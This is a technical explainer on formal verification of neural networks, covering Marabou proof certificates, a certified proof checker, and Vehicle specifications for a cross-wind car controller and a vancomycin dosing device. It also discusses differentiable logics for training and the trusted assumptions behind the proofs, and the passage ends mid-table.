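A verifier is a large program and may contain errors. A user can check a reported counterexample by running the network on that input and seeing whether the output is wrong, but a report that no counterexample exists leaves the user with no particular input to test.

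In a proof certificate, the verifier records why each part of its search for a counterexample failed. A much smaller program, the proof checker, confirms the record without repeating the search. Isac, Barrett and colleagues added certificates to Marabou, the successor to the Reluplex verifier, in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022).

They explain the method with a tiny network. It has inputs x₁, between 2 and 3, and x₂, between −1 and 1, and computes:

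```
b1 = x1 - x2      f1 = relu(b1)
b2 = -2 * f1      y  = relu(b2)
```

The verifier has to show that y never lies between 0.25 and 0.5. It splits the problem according to which ReLU nodes are active, and every case ends in a contradiction.

| Case | Assumption | Contradiction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First node inactive | b₁ ≤ 0 | b₁ = x₁ − x₂ is at least 1 |
| First active, second inactive | y = 0 | The query requires y ≥ 0.25 |
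| Both active | b₂ ≥ 0 | b₂ = −2(x₁ − x₂) is at most −2 |

The certificate is a tree with these three cases as its leaves. For the last case it stores a list of multipliers, one for each equation. Leaving out the equations with multiplier 0, the checker computes:

```
-2 * (x1 - x2 - b1 = 0)
 1 * (-2*f1 - b2   = 0)
-2 * (b1 - f1      = 0)
-----------------------------
-2*x1 + 2*x2 - b2  = 0
```

Since x₁ is at least 2, x₂ at most 1 and b₂ at least 0, the left side is at most −4 + 2 − 0 = −2. It can never equal 0, so this case has no solution. Farkas' lemma guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever a set of linear equations and bounds has no solution. A solver has to find the multipliers, but the checker can verify them using only multiplication, addition and comparison. The checker also confirms that the tree starts from the right query and that each split includes both states of a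 ReLU.

Isac and colleagues tested proof certificates on 180 queries about the ACAS Xu networks. Marabou found no counterexample for 113 of them, and writing the certificates added an average of 5.7% to its running time. Checking a certificate was usually considerably faster than solving the query.

The 113 certificates contained more than 1.46 million leaves, of which 77, spread across 16 queries, failed the check. Isac and colleagues passed these leaves to cvc5, a general SMT solver with more reliable arithmetic, which confirmed that none had a solution, taking under 20 seconds for each. Marabou's verdicts on those queries were therefore correct, even though some steps in its proofs were faulty. This suggests a practical way to combine tools, with a fast verifier doing most of the search and a slower, more exact solver repairing the few steps that fail.

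### Checking the checker

Marabou's first proof checker was a C++ program that itself used floating-point arithmetic, so a rounding error could in principle make it accept a bad certificate. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024) rewrote the checker in Imandra, a programming language and theorem prover that can do exact arithmetic. The AISEC project partly funded the work.

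The new checker reads each certificate into this type:

```
type proofTree =
  | Leaf of real list
  | Node of tree_info * tree_info
```

The type ensures that a tree either ends in a list of numbers or splits into two branches. Any list of numbers has the type `real list`, so the checker has to do the arithmetic at every leaf to confirm that the numbers are the right multipliers.

Desmartin and colleagues proved in Imandra that a leaf that passes this test has no solution. They also proved that the two branches of a ReLU split cover every possibility, and that Marabou's eight rules for tightening bounds on ReLU nodes are correct. They did not prove that the whole program accepts only valid certificates, and left that for later.

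On 90 queries about a small wheeled robot's navigation network, the C++ checker took about 0.05 seconds on average and the exact Imandra checker about 106 seconds, some 2,000 times as long. Marabou had needed only about 0.92 seconds to solve the queries and write the proofs. Desmartin and colleagues attribute much of the Imandra checker's slowness to data structures they chose to make proofs easier, and expect other structures to be faster. An earlier version, in *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023), could be exported to the language OCaml and run outside the prover, still with exact arithmetic.

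A two-minute delay matters little when an engineer verifies a network once before release, but it would be a serious obstacle for a training loop that verifies a new network every few minutes, or for the million-leaf searches of ACAS Xu. Many verifiers also don't produce certificates. In Cordeiro and colleagues' comparison of tools, Marabou produces them but α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, does not.

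### Faults that a certificate can and cannot reveal

If the checker is correct, the verifier's search does not need to be trusted. The checker rejects a certificate if the verifier skipped a case or rounded a bound so badly that the contradiction no longer holds. But the checker takes the query as given, and several faults can enter before or after the proof.

| Fault | Does the check reveal it? |
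| --- | --- |
| The verifier skips one state of a ReLU | Yes |
| The verifier relies on a bound that does not follow from the equations | Yes |
| Marabou's preprocessing changes the query | No, because it runs before the certificate begins |
| The ONNX file differs from the deployed network | No |
| The deployed program rounds or orders its sums differently | No |
| The specification does not express the policy | No |

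A certificate for the sum in the first example would prove that the answer is 1, but a program that adds in the second order would still return 0. To cover that program, an engineer would need to model its rounding in the query or separately prove a limit on the error.

A wrong specification can make the certificate shorter. If someone forgets to scale the pixels in the digit specification, no input meets the precondition, so every network passes. The certificate then needs only one leaf, which identifies a pixel with contradictory bounds, and the checker correctly accepts it. An engineer who read the certificate might suspect the mistake, because the proof uses none of the network's weights.

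## A car in a cross-wind: one Vehicle specification for training and proof

A policy usually concerns a whole system, but a network verifier checks only the network. *Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2025) connects the two with the example of a car on a straight road in a changing cross-wind. A neural network corrects the car's sideways velocity. The policy is that the car never leaves the road, as long as the wind shifts by at most 1 per time step and the position sensor is off by at most 0.25.

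The road is 6 metres wide, so the car is on it as long as its position is within 3 metres of the centre line. Boyer, Green and Moore posed the original problem in 1990 with an ordinary hand-written controller. In the new version, f is the network, a prime marks the value after the next step, and all movement is across the road:

```
wind'     = wind + shift
position' = position + velocity + wind'
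sensor'   = position' + error
velocity' = velocity + f(sensor', sensor)
```

The network receives only the new sensor reading x0 and the previous one x1, not the wind speed or the car's true position.

### From the width of the road to 1.25

The two readings are enough to predict where the car is heading. It drifted by about x0 − x1 during the last step, so without a correction it would next be near x0 + (x0 − x1), or 2·x0 − x1. An ideal controller would return the negative of this number and bring the car back to the centre. The specification allows the network to miss that ideal by a limited amount:

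|f(x0, x1) + 2·x0 − x1| < 1.25 whenever |x0| ≤ 3.25 and |x1| ≤ 3.25.

To see why this suffices, let p1, p2 and p3 be three positions in a row. Velocity and wind together moved the car from p1 to p2, so their sum was p2 − p1. For the next step, the network adds f to the velocity and the wind shifts by some amount d, which gives

p3 = p2 + (p2 − p1) + f + d.

The sensor readings were x1 = p1 + e1 and x0 = p2 + e2, where e1 and e2 are the errors. Substituting these gives

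p3 = d − 2·e2 + e1 + [f(x0, x1) + 2·x0 − x1].

The term in square brackets is the controller's deviation from the ideal. The wind contributes at most 1, the new sensor error at most 0.5, the old one at most 0.25, and the deviation less than 1.25. The total is less than 3, so the car is still on the road.

The rest of the proof is by induction. If two positions in a row are within 3 metres of the centre, both readings are within 3.25 metres, so the specification applies and the next position is also within 3 metres. The same argument then covers every later step.

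The induction also needs a safe start, because the car moves once before the network's first correction. The starting position must be within 3 metres of the centre, the sensor reading must be within 0.25 of that position, and position, velocity and wind must add up to between −2 and 2, so that a first shift of 1 cannot push the car off the road. An earlier paper, *Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2022), sets all these values to zero, which meets the conditions. The policy as stated in words omits these conditions, but without them a car could start on the centre line with a sideways velocity of 5 and leave the road whatever the network does.

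Many automatic tools for systems with neural controllers instead calculate all the states the system could reach after one step, two steps and so on. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, point out that the resulting guarantees usually cover a limited time, and that the calculation quickly becomes harder as that time grows. The induction covers any number of steps, but a person has to find the right condition to carry from one step to the next.

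### The specification in metres

Networks train best on inputs of similar, small size, so the car's software converts each reading from the range −4 to 4 metres to the range 0 to 1. Vehicle lets the engineer include this conversion in the specification. Rewritten in a shorter form, with `r` for the pair of readings, `r ! 0` for the new one and `r ! 1` for the previous one, it reads:

```
@network
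controller : Tensor Rat [2] -> Tensor Rat [1]

normalise : Tensor Rat [2] -> Tensor Rat [2]
normalise r = foreach i . (r ! i + 4.0) / 8.0

deviation r = controller (normalise r) ! 0 + 2 * r ! 0 - r ! 1

safeInput r  = forall i . -3.25 <= r ! i <= 3.25
safeOutput r = -1.25 < deviation r < 1.25

@property
safe = forall r . safeInput r => safeOutput r
```

As in the digit example, the network is in a separate file, so the same specification also works before training, when no network exists yet.

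All the limits are in metres, so an engineer who knows cars but not machine learning can check them. The verifier, however, works with the scaled inputs. If X0 and X1 are the scaled readings and y is the network's output, Vehicle asks the verifier Marabou to search for a violation of either limit:

```
0.09375 <= X0 <= 0.90625
0.09375 <= X1 <= 0.90625
y + 16*X0 - 8*X1 >= 5.25     -- first query
y + 16*X0 - 8*X1 <= 2.75     -- second query
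```

Few people would recognise that these numbers describe a road, or notice a wrong digit. The difference between this scaled description and the one in metres is the embedding gap. Vehicle's compiler calculates the scaled version from the one in metres. If Marabou finds a counterexample at X0 = 0.625 and X1 = 0.5, Vehicle converts it back to readings of 1 metre and 0 metres.

Values that are not measurements widen the gap. Cordeiro and colleagues give the example of a yes-or-no input that the software encodes as 0 or 1. A query can list the two values as separate cases, but twenty such inputs have more than a million combinations. The usual shortcut is to allow every number from 0 to 1. The verifier may then reject a network because of its behaviour at 0.97, a value that means neither yes nor no.

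Vehicle also uses its type checker to show users which part of a specification is too complex for the verifier. Some specifications are longer than 300 lines, so finding that part by hand can take a long time. Vehicle removes the types and runs the checker again with different rules, in which a type records whether an expression is linear. The checker's record of how it arrived at "non-linear" then shows which part of the specification is responsible. A similar pass determines which parts can become a loss function for training.

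The types in this specification specify sizes but not meanings, so every type would still match if the deployed program passed the two readings in the wrong order. With an ideal controller and a perfect sensor, a single wind shift of 1 would then put the car 1, 3 and 6 metres from the centre in successive steps.

### Three lemmas

Daggitt and colleagues divide the proof into three lemmas. They write f for the network and s for the surrounding program, which here is the model of the car. The function e converts real-world quantities into the network's inputs, and u converts its outputs back. For the car, e is `normalise` and u changes nothing. The complete controller is u ∘ f ∘ e, which applies e, then f, then u.

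| Lemma | Meaning for the car | Tool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| for every h, if Φ(h) then Ψ(s(h)) | Any controller that stays within 1.25 of the ideal keeps the car on the road | Agda, an interactive theorem prover |
| for every g, if Ξ(g) then Φ(u ∘ g ∘ e) | Any network that passes the scaled queries meets the limits in metres | Vehicle's compiler |
| Ξ(f) | The trained network f passes the scaled queries | Marabou |

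The network property Ξ concerns the scaled vectors, the solution property Φ concerns the controller in metres, and the program property Ψ is the formal policy. Together, the lemmas imply Ψ(s(u ∘ f ∘ e)), which means that this car with this network stays on the road.

No single tool is suited to training, verification and the system proof. According to Daggitt and colleagues, the largest network that anyone had verified entirely inside a theorem prover had a few hundred neurons. Network verifiers handle far larger networks but cannot prove properties of a car's behaviour over an unlimited number of steps. Engineers have usually written the requirement separately for each task, then judged by eye whether the three versions agreed.

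The middle lemma depends on the compiler. Daggitt and colleagues report a proof in Agda that the translations to verifier queries and to loss functions are correct. The proof covers a formal model of the language, not the compiler's Haskell code, and leaves out the export to theorem provers. In 2026, they still list the compiler as part of the trusted base. The deployed software must also use the same conversion as the specification. If a programmer divided by 10 instead of 8 in the car's software, all three lemmas would still hold, but for a controller other than the one in the car.

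The car's network has more than 20,000 nodes, while earlier theorem-prover proofs about systems with neural networks used networks of 10 or 20. In 2022, Daggitt and colleagues admitted that a network of this size is "complete overkill". The ideal controller, x1 − 2·x0, needs only a single node with two weights and would keep the car within 1.75 metres of the centre. The example therefore shows how the proof method works, but not why the car would need a neural network.

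### From a specification to a training loss

A network trained only on examples often fails a specification like this one, so Vehicle can also use the specification in training. It does this with a differentiable logic, which *Logic of Differentiable Logics* (Ślusarz, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2023) describes as a specification language with a rule that turns each specification into a loss function.

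The best-known one designed for deep learning is DL2. It translates a ≤ b as max(a − b, 0), which is 0 when the condition holds and otherwise the amount by which it fails. "And" becomes addition, and "or" becomes multiplication. If z stands for f(x0, x1) + 2·x0 − x1, the loss for the car at one pair of readings is

max(−1.25 − z, 0) + max(z − 1.25, 0).

DL2 also adds a small fixed penalty if z is exactly at a limit. Suppose the readings are x0 = 1 and x1 = 0, and the network returns 0. Then z = 2, and the loss is 2 − 1.25 = 0.75. The loss rises with the network's output, so training adjusts the weights to lower it. At an output of −0.5 the loss is 0.25, and at −0.75 the violation reaches 0.

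The specification covers every pair of readings, so the training program has to look for pairs that violate it. Vehicle uses `safeInput` as the region to search and turns `safeOutput` into the loss. The search usually changes the readings step by step to increase the loss, like the attack that many verifiers run first. For a network that always returns 0, the worst point is x0 = 3.25 and x1 = −3.25, where the loss is 9.75 − 1.25 = 8.5. After the search, the program changes the weights to reduce the loss at the points it found, and searches again.

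A user needs only a few lines of Python to load the specification, name the property and choose a logic. The rest is a normal training loop. *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* (2025) similarly lets the user swap one logic for another in PyTorch without rewriting the property.

In the published example for the car, this loss is the only training objective. An image classifier must also learn from labelled pictures, so its total loss is the usual prediction error plus λ times the specification loss. Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan (2023), in *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems*, found that λ is hard to tune and strongly affects the results. The specification has little effect on training if λ is too small, and accuracy suffers if λ is too large.

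### The faults of differentiable logics

Logicians have worked with degrees of truth for about a century, and several of their fuzzy logics are now used as loss functions too. A fuzzy logic gives each condition a value from 0 (false) to 1 (true), and training tries to raise this value instead of lowering it.

| Logic | Value of a true condition | "A and B" | Known fault |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
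| DL2 | 0 (false is above 0) | a + b | Training gets no signal once the condition holds |
| Gödel | 1 | min(a, b) | Only the worse of the two conditions affects training |
| Łukasiewicz | 1 | max(a + b − 1, 0) | Training gets no signal if a + b is below 1 |
| Product | 1 | a × b | Improving A has no effect while B is completely false |
| STL | above 0 | a smooth version of the minimum | The result depends on how the conditions are grouped |
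| QLL | 0 or below | log(eᵖᵃ + eᵖᵇ) / p | Repeating a condition changes the result |

STL here means a version of Signal Temporal Logic adapted for training. QLL, or Quantitative Linear Logic, is from 2026. Its setting p controls how closely "and" approximates the larger of the two violations.

How a loss combines broken conditions affects which mistakes training corrects. Suppose a network breaks one condition by 0.75 and another by 0.5. With the plain maximum, the loss is 0.75, and a small improvement in the second condition does not change it. DL2 adds the two to get 1.25 and gives them equal weight. QLL with p = 5 gives about 0.80, and the worse condition gets 78% of the training signal while the other gets 22%.

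Training works best if an improvement in either condition always improves the combined value, a property called shadow-lifting. Logicians also expect "A and A" to equal A, and "(A and B) and C" to equal "A and (B and C)". Varnai and Dimarogonas proved that no smooth operation on real numbers has all three properties. The reason is short. Write a ∘ b for the combined value. Grouping the conditions differently gives

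a ∘ (a ∘ b) = (a ∘ a) ∘ b = a ∘ b.

Since the operation strictly increases with its second input, equal results mean equal second inputs, so a ∘ b = b. The same argument on the other side gives a ∘ b = a. Every pair of numbers a and b would then be equal, which is impossible. Every designer of a differentiable logic therefore has to give up at least one of the assumed properties. In QLL, "A and A equals A" does not hold exactly, but the error is only log(2)/p, or about 0.14 when p is 5.

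Mistakes are also easy to make in this mathematics. In *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory*, Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues (2026) defined DL2, STL and four fuzzy logics in the theorem prover Rocq. In the process, they found and corrected errors in the literature and supplied missing parts of the proofs about shadow-lifting.

### What training achieved

Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, trained small image classifiers with different logics. They attacked each network by searching for a counterexample near each test picture. They then used Vehicle to give the same specification to Marabou for a random selection of test pictures, with a limit of 30 seconds per query. The table shows percentages averaged over five training runs.

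| Requirement | Logic | Accuracy | Attack failed | Proved | Undecided |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digits keep their label under pixel changes of 0.2 | None | 97.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| | DL2 | 97.1 | 70.4 | 10.4 | 26.4 |
| | Gödel | 97.5 | 94.7 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| | STL | 97.7 | 68.5 | 0.0 | 4.0 |
| | QLL | 96.1 | 67.7 | 46.0 | 30.0 |
| Clothes are never confused with footwear under changes of 0.1 | None | 87.4 | 35.8 | 19.0 | 1.8 |
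| | DL2 | 86.9 | 99.8 | 31.0 | 36.6 |
| | STL | 87.2 | 99.8 | 25.8 | 35.0 |
| | QLL | 85.2 | 99.0 | 87.2 | 12.0 |

QLL raised the share of proved cases far more than the other logics did, but it lowered accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points on digits and 2.2 on clothing. The results also vary a lot between training runs, and the 46.0% for digits has a standard deviation of 23.2.

The Gödel row shows why a failed attack is weak evidence that the condition holds. The attack found no counterexample for 94.7% of the test pictures, but Marabou proved none of its queries and left only 0.4% undecided, so Marabou found counterexamples for nearly all of them. One likely cause is that the attack follows the slope of the loss, and a fuzzy loss is often flat wherever the condition holds, which leaves the attack no slope to follow towards a nearby violation.

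Two of Flinkow and colleagues' results do not support their claim that QLL did substantially better than every competitor on every requirement. On a stricter form of robustness for digits, QLL and STL tied at 93.4%. On pictures of dice, where the network must never report two opposite faces at once, QLL reached 14.7% and STL 10.6%, with standard deviations of about 10 points each. Flinkow and colleagues describe the experiments as demonstrations that do not reflect real applications, and they cannot yet fully explain why QLL works better.

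### Why a low loss is no proof

Training evaluates the loss at a finite number of points. Suppose the average loss for the car is 0.0001 over 10,000 pairs of readings. This could mean a tiny violation at every pair, or a violation of 1 at a single pair and none elsewhere. In the second case, the deviation at that pair is 2.25, so the wind and sensor errors could push the car as far as 4 metres from the centre.

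Even a loss of exactly 0 at all 10,000 pairs would not rule out a violation between them. DL2 has a theorem that its loss is 0 exactly when the network satisfies the specification, but *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic* (Capucci, Atkey and colleagues, 2026) objects that in practice the loss never reaches exactly 0. The theorem also does not establish how close a network with a loss of 0.0001 is to satisfying the specification.

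A smooth logic can even evaluate a condition as true at a point where it fails. QLL's version of "or" gives slightly less than the smaller of the two violations. If a network violates both alternatives by 0.1, QLL with p = 5 gives about −0.04, which counts as true. Increasing p reduces this error but also reduces the benefit of using a smooth function.

Capucci and colleagues prove a theorem for QLL that connects every value of the loss, not just 0, to a degree of satisfaction. They call it the first such result for a differentiable logic. But it applies only to specifications without "for every" or "there is", so it does not cover the car's specification, which begins with "for every r". It also gives a degree of satisfaction, whereas the induction for the car requires that the specification definitely holds.

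Daggitt and colleagues say that training with a differentiable logic does not guarantee that the network meets the specification, and they call getting such a guarantee an open problem. Engineers still have to run the verifier after each round of training. Using one specification for both steps at least prevents them from training for one property and verifying another, a mismatch that researchers have found even for simple robustness properties. Other methods calculate guaranteed bounds on the network's output during training. Cordeiro and colleagues consider these methods stronger, but the methods usually support only a limited range of properties.

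### The wind, the sensor and the clock

How much a successful proof tells us about a real car depends on how well the model describes the car and the road. The formal version of "on the road", for example, treats the car as a point. If the car is 2 metres wide and its centre is 3 metres from the middle of the road, half of it is over the edge. To keep the whole car on the road, its centre must stay within 2 metres of the middle. The wind and the sensor can account for 1.75 metres of this, so the network could deviate from the ideal by only 0.25 instead of 1.25.

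The policy limits changes in the wind but not its speed. If the wind increases by 1 at every step, an ideal controller with a perfect sensor holds the car 1 metre from the centre. After 100 steps, the wind speed is 100 and the car's own sideways velocity is −101. With steps of one second, that is a wind of 360 kilometres per hour. No car can drive sideways that fast, but the model limits neither value. It also moves the car sideways at the full speed of the wind, although the tyres of a real car grip the road.

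The limit on sensor errors leaves a smaller margin, because each error affects two corrections, once doubled and once at its normal size. Suppose the car is at rest on the centre line in still air and the sensor wrongly reads 2 metres. An ideal controller responds with −4, and the car leaves the road in the next step. Agda and Marabou would not detect this, because the guarantee applies only if the sensor error stays within its limit.

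Real sensors rarely come with an absolute limit on their error. If a sensor's error stayed within 0.25 metres for 99.99% of its readings and it took ten readings a second, it would exceed the limit about once every 17 minutes on average. A camera system that estimates the car's position with a second neural network would be harder still, because nobody can write a complete specification for recognising a road. Daggitt and colleagues say Vehicle is not easily applied to such tasks, and regard statistical guarantees for networks used as sensors as complementary to their work.

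The model also advances in separate steps, although Daggitt and colleagues acknowledge that continuous equations would describe the car better. The car still stays on the road between readings if the wind changes smoothly, never faster than 1 per unit of time, and the network corrects the velocity at each reading. The changes in wind during two successive steps then displace the car by at most 0.5 each, which adds up to the same allowance of 1 as before. At a fraction t of the way through a step, the car is at most 3 − t(1 − t)/2 metres from the centre. The limit on the wind's rate of change must hold at every moment, because the step-by-step model would show no change if a strong gust came and went between two readings.

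Delays are more serious. In the model, each correction changes the velocity immediately, whereas a real car needs time to process the reading and turn the wheels. The table shows the position after a single wind shift of 1, with an ideal controller and a perfect sensor.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correction takes effect at once | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Correction takes effect one step late | 1 | 2 | 1 | −3 | −7 |

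With the delay, each correction responds to a position the car has already left, and by the fifth step the car is 4 metres beyond the edge of the road. Both rows use the same controller, which meets the specification, so Marabou would accept it with or without the delay. An engineer who added the delay to the Agda model would find that the induction no longer works, and would have to derive a new specification for the network.

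## A medical device: joining network proofs to system proofs

The model of the car in the cross-wind advances in separate steps, but most physical quantities change continuously. Daggitt and colleagues (2026) apply the same division of labour to a continuous system, a device that doses the antibiotic vancomycin. They prove in the theorem prover Rocq that the drug concentration in the patient's blood never exceeds a safe limit, at any moment and after any number of doses. To their knowledge, this is the first such proof for a continuous system with a neural controller in a general-purpose theorem prover.

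### The device and its equations

At regular intervals, a neural network chooses the next dose from the current drug concentration and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. The model treats the body as a single container of volume V. The drug enters the blood at a rate set by kₐ and leaves it at a rate set by kₑ. If A is the amount not yet absorbed and C the concentration in the blood, the standard equations are:

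dA/dt = −kₐ·A

dC/dt = kₐ·A/V − kₑ·C

Each loss is proportional to the amount still present, which produces exponential decay. For a single dose D, the solution is

C(D, t) = D·kₐ / (V·(kₐ − kₑ)) · (e^(−kₑt) − e^(−kₐt)).

The Rocq model starts from this formula, so the step from the differential equations to their solution is not part of the machine-checked proof. The exported example uses kₐ = 4.5, kₑ = 3.5, V = 10, a safe limit of 30, and doses 2 units of time apart. A dose of 400 then gives these concentrations:

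| Time after the dose | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Concentration | 0 | 16.6 | 12.3 | 3.4 | 0.14 |

The peak comes at time ln(kₐ/kₑ)/(kₐ − kₑ), which is about 0.25 here. For several doses, the model adds their separate contributions. This sum is exact for linear equations like these, although Daggitt and colleagues call it an overestimate.

### A limit on every dose

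Let c be the concentration when the network chooses a dose D. The network must satisfy

c + (peak concentration from D alone) ≤ 30.

With the example values, the peak is about 0.0415·D, so the largest permitted dose is about 720 when the blood contains no drug, 360 when c is 15, and zero when c is 30.

Marabou, the network verifier, cannot calculate exponentials. But the peak time depends only on kₐ and kₑ, so the two exponentials at the peak are constants, about 0.415 and 0.323. The specification replaces them with nearby fractions, so the condition Marabou checks is linear. A Rocq library for numerical bounds proves that the true values lie between those fractions.

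Like the proof for the car, the system proof is an induction, this time over the number of doses. The induction hypothesis is that the concentration has stayed within the limit until the next dose is due.

1. The interval between doses is at least as long as the time to the peak, so every earlier dose is already past its peak. Together, the earlier doses contribute c now and less from then on.
2. The new dose never contributes more than its own peak.
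3. The network's property limits the sum of these two amounts to 30. The total therefore stays within the limit until the following dose, when the same argument applies again.

The Rocq proof is about 1,200 lines long and uses about 200 different library items, many of them about derivatives and continuity. The model takes the larger of zero and the formula for each dose's contribution, which keeps the contribution at zero until the device gives the dose. Daggitt and colleagues had to prove a new rule for differentiating the larger of two functions, and the rule is now part of Rocq's analysis library.

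The network has five inputs, hidden layers of 128 and 64 ReLU nodes, and one output, for a total of 9,089 weights and biases. Daggitt and colleagues built it to show that a network can satisfy the specification, and trained it using that specification. They do not show that it treats patients well. A network that gave every patient an ineffective dose of 0.0005 would also satisfy the specification.

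The example values also make the problem easier, because less than 1% of a dose's peak remains when the next dose is due, so the drug hardly builds up. The Rocq proof also covers slower elimination, since it works for any positive, unequal kₐ and kₑ if the doses are far enough apart. But new values change the query, so each new set of patient constants needs another run of Marabou.

### One specification, four provers

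Vehicle exports the network's type and its verified property to the theorem prover, but not its weights. In Rocq, the central lines for the car are:

```
Parameter controller : InputVector -> OutputVector.
Axiom safe : forall x, safeInput x -> safeOutput x.
```

`Parameter` declares a function without defining it, and `Axiom` introduces a statement that Rocq accepts without proof. Marabou's result justifies the axiom. Imandra's version is similar. In Isabelle/HOL, the property becomes an assumption of a named context, so it holds only for proofs inside that context.

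In Agda, the property calls Vehicle each time someone checks the proof. Vehicle looks up the stored result and uses a hash, a short fingerprint of the network file, to detect whether the network has changed. This avoids rerunning the verifier, which could take hours for a large network.

| | Agda | Rocq | Isabelle/HOL | Imandra |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dependent types | Yes | Yes | No | No |
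| New lines in the prover | 396 | 1,158 | 178, plus an existing tensor library of 783 | 1,739 |
| Lines added to Vehicle | 772 | 720 | 981 | 862 |
| Can recheck cached results | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Mathematics for the device proof | Lacks real numbers and calculus | Available | Mostly available | Lacks exponentials and calculus |

Daggitt and colleagues proved the car safe in all four provers, but they proved the device safe only in Rocq. Their comparison lists Rocq as able to use the cache, although the Rocq files they print contain plain axioms and no call to Vehicle.

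Isabelle/HOL lacks dependent types, which are the usual way to record a tensor's size. If a user adds two tensors of different sizes, the result is the value `undefined` rather than a type error. Vehicle therefore checks the sizes before export and creates a separate Isabelle type for each size the networks use.

Vehicle's training and verification parts contain about 64,000 lines of code. Adding a prover reuses this code and takes fewer than 1,000 extra lines in the compiler, plus a supporting library.

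### Booleans and propositions

A Boolean is a value that a program can compute as true or false. A proposition is a statement that someone may prove or assume, even if no program can decide it. Agda and Rocq keep the two apart, but Vehicle's users write `Bool` for both, because many machine-learning engineers have never met the distinction. The compiler has to choose for them. Daggitt and colleagues illustrate the problem with this specification, slightly shortened here:

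```
@network
f : Real -> Real

neg b  = not b
calc x = if neg (x <= 0) then 0 else 1

@property
safe = neg (forall x . calc x <= f x)
```

The program must compute the condition of the `if` before choosing a branch, so `neg (x <= 0)` must be a Boolean. The statement in `safe` covers every real number and refers to a network whose weights the prover does not have. The prover therefore cannot compute whether the statement is true, so the statement must be a proposition. Since `neg` appears in both places, the exported code needs two versions of it.

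To find the right version for each place, Vehicle runs its type checker a second time with different rules, as it does when it looks for non-linear expressions:

1. It replaces `Bool` and its operations with versions that could mean either kind.
2. It requires a Boolean in the condition of every `if` and a proposition for every `forall`.
3. Ordinary type inference carries these requirements through the rest of the specification. The definition of `neg` doesn't settle the choice, so `neg` gets a general type that allows both.
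4. The compiler then makes a separate copy for each kind of use, `negBool` in `calc` and `negProp` in `safe`.

If a user puts a `forall` inside the condition of an `if`, the requirements conflict and Vehicle reports an error.

Daggitt and colleagues give a written proof that this translation preserves meaning, assuming the type checker and the copying step are correct. Their printed rules translate the Boolean "implies" as "or", which would be wrong when both sides are false, since the implication is then true and the "or" is false. This is probably a misprint, but a compiler with the same mistake could export a property that differs from the one Marabou verified.

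### Why the network stays outside the prover

Most projects that connect automatic solvers to theorem provers define everything in the prover's own language. Daggitt and colleagues consider this impractical for neural networks. PyTorch has about 3,500 operators, and a trained network can have millions of weights. Earlier projects that represented trained networks inside provers supported only three operators, and checking was still slow. Training needs machine-learning libraries that no prover they know of can use, and the finished network may have to run on specialised chips. For large inputs, even generating the verifier's queries could be too slow inside a prover. Tools built inside one prover would also be unusable in others and would discourage engineers who work in Python.

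Daggitt and colleagues gave a further reason in the first paper on Vehicle, from 2022. Companies regularly retrain their networks, so a copy inside the prover would need updating each time.

The first of the two drawbacks they accept is a larger trusted base, because Rocq cannot check the exported axiom. They consider the risk of a mistranslation low, since Vehicle's language is much smaller than a prover's.

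The second is that users cannot reason about the network's internals in the prover. A user who wanted to show in Rocq that a heavier patient never gets a smaller dose would have to add this property to the Vehicle specification and have a verifier prove it. Daggitt and colleagues know of no practical case that requires reasoning about the internals. They suggest splitting a network whose parts have a clear meaning into several networks, each with its own specification.

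### What the final theorem rests on

Marabou checks the trained network and Rocq checks the proof, so nobody has to trust the training program or the person who wrote the 1,200 lines. The claim that a real device is safe still depends on everything in this table.

| Trusted item | Example of a fault |
| --- | --- |
| Rocq's proof checker and the axioms of its libraries | Rocq accepts an invalid proof |
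| Marabou | It misses a counterexample, perhaps through rounding |
| Vehicle's compiler | The query and the Rocq axiom have different meanings |
| Exported file and stored result | Someone edits the axiom or replaces the network |
| Deployed network and code | The device rounds differently or runs another version |
| Drug model and its constants | The patient's kidneys remove the drug more slowly than kₑ implies |
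| Measurements and timing | The sensor reads too low, or a dose comes early |
| Safe limit and permitted inputs | The limit is too high for this patient |

Proof certificates could eventually remove Marabou's search from this list, but Vehicle does not yet use them.

The assumptions about the patient and the sensor are the most demanding. The car's proof allowed for sensor errors, whereas this one assumes an exact measurement. If the true concentration is 20 and the sensor reads 16, the network may choose a dose that alone would peak at 14, and the concentration could come close to 34. The specification covers only patients aged 18 to 89 who weigh 50 to 100 kilograms and have a temperature of 36.5 to 40 degrees. The model also includes an absorption stage, although hospitals usually give vancomycin intravenously for serious infections.

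The printed example also has mismatched constants. The command that starts the verification sets kₐ to 3.5 and kₑ to 4.5, but the exported Rocq file sets kₐ to 4.5 and kₑ to 3.5. Both constants are real numbers, so either assignment would type-check. If the exported values were right for the patient and Marabou used the command's values, doses about 29% above the proper limit could pass verification.

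Daggitt and colleagues adapted the specification because Marabou has difficulty with strict inequalities, and this created a smaller mismatch. The exported version requires every dose to be above zero, and below 0.001 when the concentration is between 29.7 and 30. At exactly 30, even the smallest dose breaks the limit. The excess is under 0.00005 and is medically unimportant, but the condition the main theorem needs doesn't follow from these axioms. Daggitt and colleagues say the original specification is sufficient.

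The total in the theorem also includes only the device's doses, not any drug already in the blood at the start, although this initial concentration affects the first dose. The same induction would work with the initial amount included, as long as that amount only falls.

### Automatic reachability tools

Reachability tools are an automatic alternative to a hand-written induction like the car's. For each step, they calculate a set that contains every state the system could reach and check that the set includes no unsafe state.

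The calculated sets are usually larger than the true ones, and the excess can grow. This happens, for example, when x starts between 0 and 1 and halves at each step, but a simple tool calculates each step as x − 0.5·x with intervals, treating the two terms as independent.

| Step | True range | Calculated range |
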